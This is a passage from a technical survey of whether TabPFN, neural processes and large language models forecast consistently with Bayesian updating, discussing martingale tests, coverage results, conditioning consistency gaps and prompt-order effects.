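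*TabMGP* (Ng, Fong and colleagues, 2025) looked for drift in TabPFN directly. They started with 100 simulated rows, each with two features and a yes-or-no label, and extended them to about 1,100 rows with labels drawn from the network's own forecasts. At intervals, they compared the current forecast with the average forecast one step later, and added up the absolute differences. Under Battiston and Cappello's proposed condition, this total should level off, but it did not clearly do so for the ten feature values tested.

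They consider the result ambiguous, because by the end any drift was smaller than the network's numerical precision. Absolute differences can't cancel, so rounding noise of 0.0001 per step would add up to 0.1 over 1,000 steps even if the forecasts had no drift. The test also gave every simulated row the same features as the test row. That design raised the exact forecast from 0.74 to 0.82 in the two-task example, so the prior could account for some of the early drift.

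Ng and colleagues then used roll-outs to estimate uncertainty about the coefficients of linear and logistic regressions. TabPFN doesn't predict features, so they drew each new row's features at random from the rows already in the context and used TabPFN to predict the label. They ran 100 roll-outs per dataset, mostly of 500 steps, and built a region that should contain the true coefficients 95 per cent of the time. The table shows how often the region contained them, over 100 datasets per setting. The Bayesian bootstrap resamples whole rows. The parametric posterior is an ordinary Bayesian regression whose prior was fitted to the same data.

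| Type of data | Settings | TabPFN roll-outs | Bayesian bootstrap | Parametric posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, simulated | 7 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.46–0.66 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Linear, real | 9 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.66–0.95 | 0.84–1.00 |
| Logistic, simulated | 4 | 0.78–0.91 | 0.78–0.91 | 0.52–0.60 |
| Logistic, real | 10 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.68–1.00 | 0.09–1.00 |

TabPFN's regions were the most reliable overall, but were too wide for the simulated linear data and too narrow for the simulated logistic data. The estimates settled within 500 steps in most settings and within 1,000 in the slower ones. Ng and colleagues conclude that a model can give useful uncertainty estimates without strictly satisfying the martingale property.

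That conclusion is reasonable if you only want intervals that contain the truth. But good coverage doesn't show that the recovered posterior is a Bayesian update of any prior. Roll-outs that settle don't show this either, because roll-outs of the moving average also settle even though its predictions violate Bayes' rule.

Nagler and Rügamer avoid relying on a PFN's own updates by using it only for the first forecast. A fixed formula then mixes each simulated label into the forecast, with some smoothing, so that the forecasts form an exact martingale. On eight real datasets, they computed 90 per cent intervals for a high quantile of the label. The intervals contained the reference value 79 to 99 per cent of the time with TabPFN and 72 to 91 per cent with TabICL, compared with 57 to 90 per cent for ordinary bootstrap intervals with TabPFN. The reference values came from a second PFN fitted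 to the other 80 per cent of the data, so the comparison can't reveal errors that both networks share. The width of the intervals also depends on the step size in the updating formula. These results therefore support the quality of the first forecast but don't test how a PFN itself updates.

### Reading uncertainty from past updates

Fortini and colleagues applied their estimate of epistemic variance to TabPFN version 2.5. The estimate adds up the squared changes in the forecast as the real data arrive. The table shows how often their 95 per cent bands contained the true probabilities, over 50 simulated datasets with ten features. Joint coverage requires the band to contain the true probability at every test point.

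| Data | Rows | Coverage at single points | Joint coverage | Joint coverage, Nagler and Rügamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 200 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Linear | 500 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poisson counts | 200 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Poisson counts | 500 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Poisson counts | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

With 1,000 rows, the bands do well on both kinds of data, but with 200 rows of counts, about half of them miss at one or more points. Nagler and Rügamer's method fails on the counts because its smoothing formula suits continuous labels.

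Fortini and colleagues did not test whether TabPFN meets the drift conditions that their coin-tossing transformers appeared to meet, and an earlier attempt to check stricter conditions was inconclusive because of simulation noise. They also had to assume how fast TabPFN's updates shrink. The case for using the method with TabPFN therefore depends on the coverage results.

Row order affects the sum of squared changes in the forecast, even though it has no effect on the final forecast. If the rows were sorted by label, the forecast would barely move at first and the sum would be misleading, so Fortini and colleagues shuffle the rows before computing it. The path of an exact Bayesian forecaster also depends on the order of the data, so this sensitivity is not a sign of incoherence.

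A more serious limitation is that the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is unreliable far from the data. In two classification problems, TabPFN forecast all classes as about equally likely in regions with no nearby observations, and the method attributed almost all of this uncertainty to irreducible randomness. One would expect the uncertainty to be mostly epistemic, because more data from those regions would reduce it. The epistemic estimate is low because the forecast there hardly changed as data were added. Suppose a forecaster has uniform priors for two unrelated coins and sees only the first one tossed. The forecast for the second coin stays at 1/2, so the formula estimates its epistemic variance as zero, but the true value is 1/12. Fortini and colleagues suggest that low values far from the data could still be useful in searches that should stay close to known examples.

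### The case for prior-fitting, and its limits

Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that PFNs will come to dominate most applications of Bayesian prediction. Standard methods need a formula for the probability of the data under each explanation, whereas a PFN needs only a program that simulates datasets. A researcher who expects missing values or unusual noise can add them to the simulator. The PFN is trained once, and each new dataset then needs only a single pass through the network. A PFN that predicts how a machine-learning model's accuracy will improve during training was over 10,000 times faster than the previous Bayesian method. They also expect computing power to keep growing faster than the supply of real data, which favours training on simulations. As evidence, they cite TabPFN, which did better in 5 seconds on tables of up to 10,000 rows than any competing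 method did after 4 hours of tuning.

These arguments about speed, flexibility and accuracy are strong, but none of them requires a PFN's forecasts to be consistent with one another. The claim that the forecasts are Bayesian depends on the network minimizing its training loss, and Nagler points out that this loss does not constrain forecasts at context sizes the network never saw in training. The first TabPFN was trained on contexts of at most 1,023 rows, so there is no reason to expect it to match a Bayesian forecaster, with any prior, on much larger ones.

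The network still improved on larger datasets, and Nagler explains why by splitting its error into variance, the part that changes from one sample of data to another, and bias, the part that remains after averaging over samples. In a one-layer transformer, the variance vanishes as rows are added, whatever the weights, because each row gets a smaller and smaller share of the attention. For the bias to vanish across a wide range of problems, rows far from the test point must eventually stop affecting the forecast, but attention with fixed weights always leaves them some influence.

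An experiment with the first TabPFN supported this analysis. On simulated data with five features, the variance of the forecasts kept falling in proportion to 1/n, but their bias stopped falling at about 1,000 rows. When Nagler gave the network only the rows nearest to each test point, the bias continued to fall, though the variance was slightly higher. Without this correction, the forecasts settle around a wrong value as data are added.

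An exact Bayesian forecaster whose prior excludes the truth settles on the closest explanation the prior allows, so converging on a wrong answer doesn't prove that a forecaster is incoherent. Kobialka and colleagues show that a non-separable prior can make the wrong answer worse. The closest explanation is then the one that best fits the features and labels together, and it may predict the labels far less well than another explanation the prior allows.

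To estimate a drug's effect from medical records, one has to allow for confounding, such as sicker patients being more likely to receive the drug. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) reports that existing PFNs can have priors that favour datasets with almost no confounding, which can leave their estimates of the average effect biased however many patients are added. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) derives a similar result for an idealised PFN that computes its posterior exactly, so better training on the same prior would not solve the problem.

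The first of these papers proposes applying a standard statistical bias correction to the posterior afterwards. The corrected estimates approach the true effect as data accumulate, but the adjusted distribution is generally not the one that Bayes' rule gives under the network's prior.

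## Do neural processes update consistently as observations arrive?

A neural process works much like a prior-fitted network. The main difference is the training data. Prior-fitted networks usually learn from simulated datasets, whereas neural processes often learn from real ones, such as weather records. Weather stations keep producing data, so a neural process may have to revise its forecasts after every observation.

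### Encoding, averaging and decoding

Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional Neural Processes*, introduced the simplest version, the conditional neural process (CNP). It makes a forecast in three steps:

1. An encoder network turns each context point (an input with its output) into a list of numbers.
2. An operation that ignores order, usually averaging, combines these lists into one list of the same length.
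3. A decoder network takes the combined list and a new input, and returns a forecast. In regression, this is the mean and variance of a normal distribution.

Updating is cheap, because a new observation changes only the average and the earlier points don't need encoding again.

A tiny CNP can be exactly Bayesian for coin tosses if its encoder turns heads into the pair (1, 1) and tails into (1, 0), and the pairs are added instead of averaged. The sum contains the number of tosses and the number of heads, so the decoder can apply the coin formula, (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). Averaging would lose the number of tosses, the same limitation Nagler found in a one-layer prior-fitted network.

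At each training step, Garnelo and colleagues give the network part of a dataset as context and score its forecasts by log loss. Training therefore favours the posterior predictive distribution, as it does for other networks trained on many tasks. But Garnelo and colleagues warn that training doesn't guarantee that forecasts from different contexts are consistent with a single prior.

In *Transformer Neural Processes*, Nguyen and Grover (2022) replaced the averaging step with attention. Their standard version, TNP-D, uses the same attention pattern between the context and the targets (the points to predict) as prior-fitted networks, so its predictions also don't depend on the order of a fixed context. On smooth functions drawn from a Gaussian process, TNP-D reached a log-likelihood of 1.39 (higher is better), compared with 0.26 for the CNP. These values can be positive because a probability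 density can exceed 1.

### Two joint predictions from one network

A CNP or TNP-D that predicts several targets in one pass treats them as independent given the context, as a prior-fitted network does. Conditioning this joint prediction on the true value of one target would leave the predictions for the others unchanged. But adding that value to the context changes them, so the network's updates contradict its joint prediction.

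Suppose the standardised temperatures at two nearby places each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. Before seeing any observations, a perfectly trained network predicts the correct distribution for each temperature, but its one-pass joint prediction leaves out the correlation. If the first temperature is then observed to be 1, the network's new forecast for the second has mean 0.9 and variance 0.19, whereas conditioning the one-pass prediction on that value would leave the mean at 0 and the variance at 1. The one-pass prediction's average log loss is 0.83 nats higher than that of the correct joint distribution, and further training cannot reduce this gap.

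The independence is easy to see in images. When Garnelo and colleagues gave a CNP one uninformative pixel of a handwritten digit, it predicted the average of all the digits in the dataset. Sampling each pixel independently from that prediction doesn't produce a digit, and Garnelo and colleagues note that the model cannot generate coherent samples.

The alternative is to predict one target, add its value to the context, and then predict the next. Bruinsma (2022), in *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes*, proposed using CNPs this way without changing how they are trained. This produces the joint distribution of the network's prediction rule, as defined at the start, which can represent dependence between targets. Mortimer and colleagues found that this raised TNP-D's average log-likelihood per target from 0.431 to 0.767 on Gaussian-process data. For forecasting temperatures at many stations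 at the same future time, it rose from −2.571 to −1.749. For filling in missing temperatures, it rose only from −1.703 to −1.670, probably because those targets depend less on one another once the context is known.

The drawback is that the joint prediction can now depend on the order of the targets, because a real network makes small errors that vary with the context.

Bruinsma distinguishes two requirements. Consistency over the target set means that a forecast doesn't change when someone drops or reorders other targets. Consistency over the context set, or conditioning consistency, means that adding a point to the context gives the same result as conditioning the joint prediction on that point. One-pass prediction satisfies the first requirement but not the second.

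A model that satisfies both conditions must be Bayesian. Its joint predictions before it sees any data define a distribution over functions, which acts as the prior. Conditioning consistency then makes every later prediction equal to that prior conditioned on the data. Bruinsma notes that nearly all neural processes, with the notable exception of BRUNO, lack conditioning consistency, and suggests that they avoid the computation Bayes' rule requires by giving it up.

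A neural process that models the dependence between targets can still update inconsistently. Nguyen and Grover also built TNP-ND, which outputs a joint normal distribution with correlations between the targets. Its predictions don't depend on the order of the targets, but the network has to run again when a point is added to the context, and the new forecast may not match the old joint distribution conditioned on that point. Another version, TNP-A, learns to predict targets one at a time and averages over random orders. On the smooth functions, TNP-ND reached a log-likelihood of 1.46 and TNP-A 1.63.

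### Reading the context in order

In TNP-D, the representation of each context point depends on all the others, so the network must recompute all of them whenever a new observation arrives. The computation per update therefore grows with the square of the context size. Mortimer and colleagues designed the incremental transformer neural process (incTNP) to avoid this. It uses causal masking, a technique from language models in which each point attends only to itself and earlier points. Earlier representations then stay the same when a new observation arrives, so the network can store them and process only the new point. This makes the computation per update grow in proportion to the context size. With a million context points, TNP-D was about 650 times slower than incTNP.

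The drawback of this faster approach is that the order of the context matters. Each point's representation contains information only about that point and those before it, so reordering the same data changes the representations and therefore the forecasts.

Masking also allows a different training method, which Mortimer and colleagues call incTNP-Seq. It treats each dataset as one sequence and trains the network to predict every point from the points before it in a single pass. The training loss then covers every context size up to the length of the sequence, and it is the same as the loss from predicting a stream of observations one at a time. TNP-D cannot be trained this way, because each prediction could draw on representations that already contain the value being predicted.

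The table shows average log-likelihoods per target when each model predicts one target at a time.

| Task | TNP-D | incTNP | incTNP-Seq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process functions | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| Filling in missing temperatures | −1.670 | −1.708 | −1.654 |
| Forecasting temperatures | −1.749 | −1.754 | −1.688 |

Masking slightly reduces the network's accuracy under ordinary training, but sequence training more than offsets the loss. On the Gaussian-process functions, the difference between TNP-D and incTNP-Seq is within the standard error.

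### The KL-gap comparison

Mortimer and colleagues tested whether masking makes updates less consistent. They used functions of one input between −2 and 2, drawn from Gaussian processes with varying smoothness. Each model started with 20 fixed points and then predicted 40 more under teacher forcing, in many random orders. They scored each model with the hybrid version of the KL gap.

They plot the gaps but don't list the values. The gaps for incTNP-Seq and incTNP were both similar to TNP-D's. They conclude that most of the inconsistency comes from the lack of conditioning consistency in all three networks rather than from the masking.

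The similar scores are only weak evidence for this, since two models can score alike on the hybrid measure merely by learning at similar rates.

The 20 starting points also make the test easy. Across a range of 4, they lie about 0.2 apart on average, while the functions vary over distances of 0.25 to 1. The points therefore determine most of each function before the test begins, so any model has little opportunity to update badly. Mortimer and colleagues chose 20 so that a competing method, WISKI, would train stably.

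The second experiment is more demanding because it starts from only 3 points, typically far apart, and continues for 100 predictions. The gap for incTNP-Seq was only marginally higher than TNP-D's, and its log loss was lower. The gap for incTNP was slightly larger, but within the margin of error. The lower log loss of incTNP-Seq may partly reflect its training, which included contexts longer than the 64-point maximum for the standard networks. If this experiment used the same networks, TNP-D made 38 of its 100 predictions from contexts longer than any it had trained on.

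WISKI is a fast approximation to a Gaussian process. Exact inference takes more computation as data accumulate, so WISKI interpolates between reference points on a fixed grid (32 of them in this experiment). It had a larger KL gap than any of the neural processes and predicted less accurately. Mortimer and colleagues attribute this to the interpolation, but their set-up doesn't isolate that effect, because they also adjusted the settings of WISKI's Gaussian process with one step of gradient descent after each observation. Changing the prior in this way would make predictions depend on the order of the observations even if every other calculation were exact.

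The comparison was also uneven because the neural processes had trained on about 3.2 million simulated functions, while WISKI had to learn the settings for each function from its 20 starting points. WISKI was also slow to run, so its gap was estimated from fewer datasets (128 instead of 2,000) and a mixture of fewer orderings (64 instead of 256), and the number of orderings affects the bias of the estimate. The result is fair evidence about WISKI as people would use it on a stream, but not about approximate Gaussian processes in general. The second experiment left WISKI out because it was numerically unstable with 3 starting points.

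Mortimer and colleagues limit their conclusion to "the streaming setting we study", in which observations arrive one at a time and true values are added to the context. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about roll-outs, where an early error can affect every later forecast. Mortimer and colleagues suggest separate tests for data that arrive in batches, for very long streams, and for errors that build up along a stream. On tables, the networks stayed accurate in streams of over 30,000 rows after training on at most 1,024, but nobody measured their consistency at that length. All of these results come from one training run per model, so they don't show how much the gap varies between runs.

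### More direct measures of order dependence

Mortimer and colleagues also provide better evidence that masking does little harm. They had the models predict targets one at a time and measured how much the log-likelihood per target varied across random orders of the targets. This measure is closely related to the variance measure of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, and unlike the hybrid KL gap, it is zero for an exact Bayesian forecaster. The log-likelihood varied about equally for TNP-D and incTNP-Seq, and slightly more for incTNP. Although TNP-D ignores the order of its context by design, it had no clear advantage over incTNP-Seq when the context grew.

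With a fixed context, the order of the observations can affect only the masked networks. Mortimer and colleagues compared the forecast from one ordering of the context with the average over many orderings. With 128 context points, the masked networks were about as sensitive to order as WISKI, or less so. With 8 points, the order effect was about as large as TNP-A's random sampling error, smaller than the error with 50 samples and larger than the error with 100.

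They also measured how much the order dependence reduces accuracy. The table shows the gain in log-likelihood per target from averaging forecasts over 100 orderings of the context instead of using one.

| Data | incTNP | incTNP-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, training contexts up to 64 points | 0.0062 | 0.0053 |
| Gaussian process, training contexts up to 512 points | 0.0017 | 0.0012 |
| Simulated tables | 0.0073 | 0.0060 |

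Ten orderings gave most of the gain. The gains are small, but they measure only the effect of context order, so we can't conclude from them that a rule is close to exchangeable.

Random orderings may also be easier for a model than the order in which real data arrive. Mortimer and colleagues tested two other orderings on a version of incTNP-Seq that can start from an empty context. When they added the point with the most uncertain predicted output at each step, average accuracy on 4,096 test datasets was in the top 1 per cent of a million random shuffles. Adding the least uncertain point each time gave an average well below that of any of the shuffles.

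This shows that the effect of order is systematic, but not that it is large. Each shuffle reordered all 4,096 datasets, so most of the random effects cancelled in the average. A consistent improvement of 0.04 times the standard deviation of the order effect on a single dataset would have been enough to reach the top 1 per cent. Still, a sensor that moves slowly across a region produces points close to the previous ones, and that order is more like the unfavourable order than a random shuffle is.

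### The conditioning consistency gap

Young (2026), in *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes*, takes a theoretical approach and asks how inconsistency changes as the context grows. Let C be a context of n points and C⁺ the same context with one more observation. For a target with input x, the conditioning consistency gap is

Δ = KL( q(y | x, C⁺) ‖ q(y | x, C) )

This is the divergence from the forecast after the new observation to the forecast before it. The one-pass joint prediction treats the new observation and the target as independent, so conditioning it on the observation would leave the target's forecast unchanged. Young therefore counts any change as a departure from consistency.

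For a simple CNP, one can calculate the gap exactly. Suppose that the network averages its encodings, the forecast mean is a linear function W of the average, and the forecast variance σ² is constant. Let r be the average encoding of the n context points and h the encoding of the new one. The new average is

r⁺ = (n·r + h) / (n + 1)

Subtracting r gives

r⁺ − r = (h − r) / (n + 1)

The forecast mean therefore moves by W(h − r)/(n + 1). The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance is the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ², so

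Δ = [W(h − r)]² / (2σ²(n + 1)²)

Each new point moves the average by an amount proportional to 1/(n + 1), and the divergence depends on the square of that movement, so the gap shrinks like 1/n².

If no encoding is longer than B and W stretches a vector by at most a factor of A, then h and r are at most 2B apart and the gap is at most 2A²B²/(σ²(n + 1)²). When A, B and σ all equal 1, this bound is 0.056 nats for 5 context points, 0.00077 for 50 and 0.00020 for 100.

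Young shows that a CNP can reach the limit, using an encoder that outputs +B for a positive observation and −B for a negative one. If every context point is negative, the average is −B, so a new positive observation is as far from the average as possible and the gap equals the upper limit. When new observations resemble the old ones, the gap is much smaller.

The 1/n² rate also holds for smooth nonlinear decoders and for forecasts whose variance changes with the context. In simulations with six such decoders, Young fitted a power of n to the gap and found that all six exponents were close to −2. A decoder based on a square root had an exponent of about −1 when the average encoding was exactly zero, where the slope of the square root is infinite. A very steep decoder keeps the 1/n² rate, but its gap can be large for small contexts.

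Young concludes that inconsistency is worst with fewer than ten context points and negligible above about fifty, and suggests this explains why CNPs work well in practice. The proofs don't cover TNP-D or incTNP, because a new point changes the attention weights as well as adding a term to the average. Young leaves those models to future work.

### A coherent forecaster also has a gap

The conditioning consistency gap measures the size of an update, so even an exact Bayesian forecaster can have a nonzero gap. For example, after 10 heads and 10 tails, the uniform-prior coin formula forecasts heads with probability 0.500. Another head raises this to 12/23, or 0.522, which gives a gap of 0.00095 nats. The formula is still exactly exchangeable, and the tiny coin CNP described earlier implements it perfectly.

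The coin formula's gap even shrinks at the same rate. If heads and tails are equal after n tosses, another head produces a gap of about 1/(2(n + 3)²). Any forecaster that ends up giving each observation about the same weight should show this 1/n² rate, whether or not its updates follow Bayes' rule.

A gap of zero is not good evidence of coherence either. The constant rule always has a gap of zero because it never learns. The majority rule also has a gap of zero whenever one symbol leads by two or more, because its forecast stays at 0.9 whatever the next symbol is.

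Young acknowledges part of this problem, writing that "a nonzero gap is what makes CNPs useful" because a model with no gap would ignore new evidence. In the same remark, Young distinguishes a Gaussian process, which conditions a well-defined joint distribution, from a CNP, which recomputes its average. Young then describes the gap as the distance between the CNP's update and any update a valid conditioning rule could produce. The coin example contradicts that description, because its update is valid and the gap is still positive.

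The gap measures how much the two ways of predicting a pair of points disagree. Its average over the model's own forecast for the new observation equals the KL divergence from the one-at-a-time joint prediction to the one-pass prediction. For the two nearby temperatures, this average is 0.83 nats, the same as the extra log loss calculated earlier. All of that loss comes from the one-pass prediction's assumption of independence, because the one-at-a-time prediction was exactly right.

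The average conditioning consistency gap also limits how much order can matter for the next two points. The one-pass prediction is a product of separate forecasts, so it is exchangeable, and no exchangeable distribution is closer to a rule than the rule's own symmetrised version. The KL gap over two points therefore cannot exceed this average, so order can hardly matter if the model's forecasts hardly move.

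But this limit can be far too loose to separate a coherent model from an incoherent one. Suppose the data come from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 1, and nine observations have arrived. A Bayesian forecaster with a flat prior on the mean forecasts a normal distribution centred on the sample mean, with variance 1 + 1/9. The variance of this forecast shrinks as more data arrive. A simple CNP could use the same centre but keep its variance fixed at 1, which makes it slightly dependent on order.

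| Forecaster | Average conditioning consistency gap (nats) | KL gap over the next two points (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with a flat prior | 0.00503 | 0 |
| Sample mean with fixed variance | 0.00500 | 0.0000125 |

The Bayesian forecaster has the slightly larger conditioning consistency gap. For the fixed-variance CNP, the KL gap is about 1/(8(n + 1)⁴), so its dependence on the order of two points shrinks much faster than the 1/n² rate.

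Small gaps can also add up when a model predicts many targets in one pass. Under the coin formula, after 10 heads and 10 tails, treating the next 20 tosses as independent increases the expected log loss by about 0.12 nats, more than 100 times the gap for a single added toss. Young's threshold of about fifty points applies to one new observation and one target. A user who needs joint predictions for hundreds of weather stations may therefore need a much larger context, or have to predict the stations one at a time.

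## Are large language models Bayesian when they learn from examples in a prompt?

Large language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, given "Paris: France, Tokyo: Japan, Cairo:", a model continues with "Egypt". Prior-fitted networks and neural processes also learn from their context, but their developers trained them for that purpose on many separate datasets. Language models acquired the ability from ordinary text, so there is less reason to expect their predictions to match those of a Bayesian forecaster.

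### The hidden-concept hypothesis

In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. In their model of text, every document has a hidden concept that determines how its words follow one another. To predict such text well, a language model has to infer the concept from the words so far. The examples in a prompt also share a concept, so the same inference would reveal the task. According to Falck and colleagues, Xie and colleagues proved this for a perfectly trained model and documents generated by hidden Markov models.

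If a model's predictions depend on the order of the examples, that alone doesn't refute this hypothesis. Falck and colleagues note that the Bayesian model in the proof doesn't treat the examples in a prompt as exchangeable either, although under the proof's other assumptions it behaves much like one that does.

Training on text gives less reason to expect exchangeable forecasts than training on simulated tasks does. Log loss favours the posterior predictive distribution for the training data, so it favours exchangeable forecasts only when the data are exchangeable. In the simulations, researchers could choose data whose order carried no information, but order matters in most text on the internet.

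Suppose that 90 per cent of the coin-toss sequences in the training text come from real tosses of a fair coin. People made up the other 10 per cent, switching between heads and tails 60 per cent of the time because they thought it looked more random. An ideal predictor of this text gives heads-tails-heads-tails a probability of 0.067 and heads-heads-tails-tails a probability of 0.061. The predictor uses Bayes' rule to infer where the sequence came from, but its forecasts aren't exchangeable, because they depend on the order of the tosses. Lists of independent observations are also a tiny share of all text, so errors on them add almost nothing to the training loss.

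If a model has an implied posterior, a well-chosen prompt could shift that posterior and so steer what the model writes. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on small transformers trained on simulated data, but not on language models.

### The martingale tests of 2024

Falck and colleagues tested language models for the martingale property, which requires that a model's own simulated observations leave its forecast unchanged on average. They used Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their prompts stated that the observations were independent and identically distributed.

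| Data | Observations in context | Simulated observations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50 | 25 | Most models passed, but GPT-4 failed on two of the three coins |
| Coin tosses | 50 | 100 | Failures were more frequent |
| Normally distributed numbers with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | All models except GPT-3.5 failed |
| Symptoms and diagnoses in words | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed |

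The three coins landed heads 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the time. In the last task, half the patients had a fever, and the disease was present in 70 per cent of patients with a fever and 30 per cent of the others. (An appendix gives the sizes for this task as 100 and 50.)

The drift grew as the roll-out got longer. When Llama 2 and Mistral extended 100 tosses by another 1,000, the share of ones kept rising. Falck and colleagues also tried replacing the digits with random words such as "tiger" and "hedgehog", but this made no important difference.

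GPT-3.5 passed the test on normally distributed numbers, but the numbers it simulated had a variance of 0.71 instead of the 1 stated in the prompt. A Bayesian forecaster who accepted the stated variance would produce a variance slightly above 1, because the forecast must also account for uncertainty about the mean. When the true mean was 0 instead of −1, many models appeared to pass the test on short roll-outs, so the result depends on the setting.

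Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the spread of the roll-outs shrank as they added fair coin tosses to the context. It shrank at close to the Bayesian rate for Mistral and the largest GPT-3, but more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when the context was short. A prior concentrated near the true value could explain that overconfidence, but it would also make the spread too small after many tosses, and GPT-3.5's spread was too large by then.

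GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst. They were also the only models in the study with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are otherwise similar, so Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have made the models less Bayesian. They also fine-tuned a small GPT-3 on 10,000 simulated coin-toss sequences, with biases drawn from the uniform prior. This brought it closer to the martingale property, but it still failed some checks.

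### Coin tosses, priors and memory

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They studied small open models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2. Before seeing any tosses, every model favoured heads when its forecasts were averaged over 50 wordings of the prompt. Telling models without instruction tuning how biased the coin was had little effect, and they still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 per cent. Showing the models tosses worked better. Three tosses improved the forecasts considerably, though some error remained after 100. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the error to poor priors rather than faulty updating.

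Their evidence about updating is harder to interpret. They fitted each model's forecasts with a version of Bayes' rule that discounts old tosses. It keeps a running count of heads and tails, and multiplies both counts by a factor γ before adding each new toss:

heads ← γ · heads + (1 if the toss is heads, otherwise 0)

tails ← γ · tails + (1 if the toss is tails, otherwise 0)

The forecast probability of heads is the heads count divided by the total. If both counts start at 1, then γ = 1 gives the uniform-prior coin formula. With a smaller γ, the total approaches 1/(1 − γ), which is the effective number of tosses the forecast uses. The table shows the fitted values for the three models that Gupta and colleagues tested both with and without instruction tuning.

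| Model | γ without tuning | Tosses remembered | γ with tuning | Tosses remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Even a γ of 0.88 makes forecasts depend strongly on order, although Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight. With both counts starting at 1, the forecast for heads is 0.22 after ten heads followed by ten tails, and 0.78 after ten tails followed by ten heads. The coin formula gives 0.5 in both cases.

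A model that discounts in this way would still pass the martingale tests. Each toss moves the forecast part of the way towards the observed outcome, and the fraction doesn't depend on the outcome, so the rule is an exact martingale. In the long run the rule becomes the moving average discussed earlier, which moves a fifth of the way towards each new toss when γ is 0.8. The short coin roll-outs that most models passed in 2024 therefore don't rule out strong dependence on the order of the tosses.

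However, Gupta and colleagues fitted γ to sequences in which the coin landed heads 75 per cent of the time for the first 50 tosses and 25 per cent of the time for the next 50. Discounting old tosses is sensible when the coin changes, so these fits don't show how the models would treat an unchanging coin.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on coins whose bias stayed fixed. They showed the models 100 tosses, one at a time, and compared the forecasts with those of the coin formula. The smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 1/2. The larger models distinguished the coins more clearly, but their forecasts were often too extreme, near 0 or 1 when the formula's were still moderate.

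Forecasts that overshoot the observed frequency can still be exchangeable. Suppose a forecaster's prior allows only two coins, one that lands heads 5 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 95 per cent of the time. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, an exactly Bayesian forecast is 0.95. To distinguish a bad prior from incoherent updating, one would have to reorder the tosses and check whether the forecast changes. Samanta and colleagues also found that the smaller models gave visibly different forecasts when the same tosses arrived in a single prompt instead of over a conversation, which is harder to attribute to a prior.

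### The cost of prompt order

Falck and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Lu and colleagues, who found that reordering the examples in a prompt could reduce a model's accuracy at classifying text from state of the art to chance. Effects measured more recently are much smaller.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, argue that a model that fails an exchangeability test need not be a poor predictor. They ask how much order dependence increases log loss. They gave two Qwen 2.5 models sequences of 256 symbols and compared each model's forecast of the next symbol with that of a Bayesian model. The Bayesian model used a formula like the coin formula, but added 1/2 to each count instead of 1. To avoid zero probabilities, they mixed each Qwen model's forecast with 1 per cent of a uniform distribution.

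| Model | Extra loss with two symbols (bits) | Extra loss with four symbols (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.011 | 0.022 |

For comparison, a perfect forecast of a fair coin toss has a loss of 1 bit. When Chlon and colleagues averaged the two-symbol forecasts over many orderings, the divergence from the Bayesian forecast was 0.0022 bits for the smaller model and 0.0010 bits for the larger. These divergences were computed in the opposite direction from those in the table, so the two sets are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that order accounts for most of the remaining error.

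The averaged forecasts were also closer to Bayesian forecasts than to the observed frequencies. After four symbols, the smaller model's divergence from the Bayesian forecast was 0.13 bits less than its divergence from the frequencies. Unlike the frequencies, the model assigns some probability to symbols that haven't appeared yet.

Forecasts can depend considerably on the order of the examples even when the average extra loss is small. Chlon and colleagues prove that the mean squared difference between the forecasts from two random orderings is at most twice the average extra loss in nats. An extra loss of 0.020 bits is 0.014 nats, so the typical difference could be as large as 17 percentage points. Their measurements cover only forecasts that follow real observations, so they don't show whether the same models drift in roll-outs.

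On more practical tasks, sensitivity to the order of the examples raises the log loss by widely varying amounts. Chlon and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with eight worked examples in each prompt. Averaging the model's forecasts over 16 orders of the examples reduced the log loss by 0.0023 nats and had no clear effect on accuracy. Of the 359 questions that the averaged forecast got wrong, the model got 319 wrong in every order. On multiple-choice versions of school mathematics problems, averaging over eight orders reduced the log loss by 0.048 nats, again with little change in accuracy.

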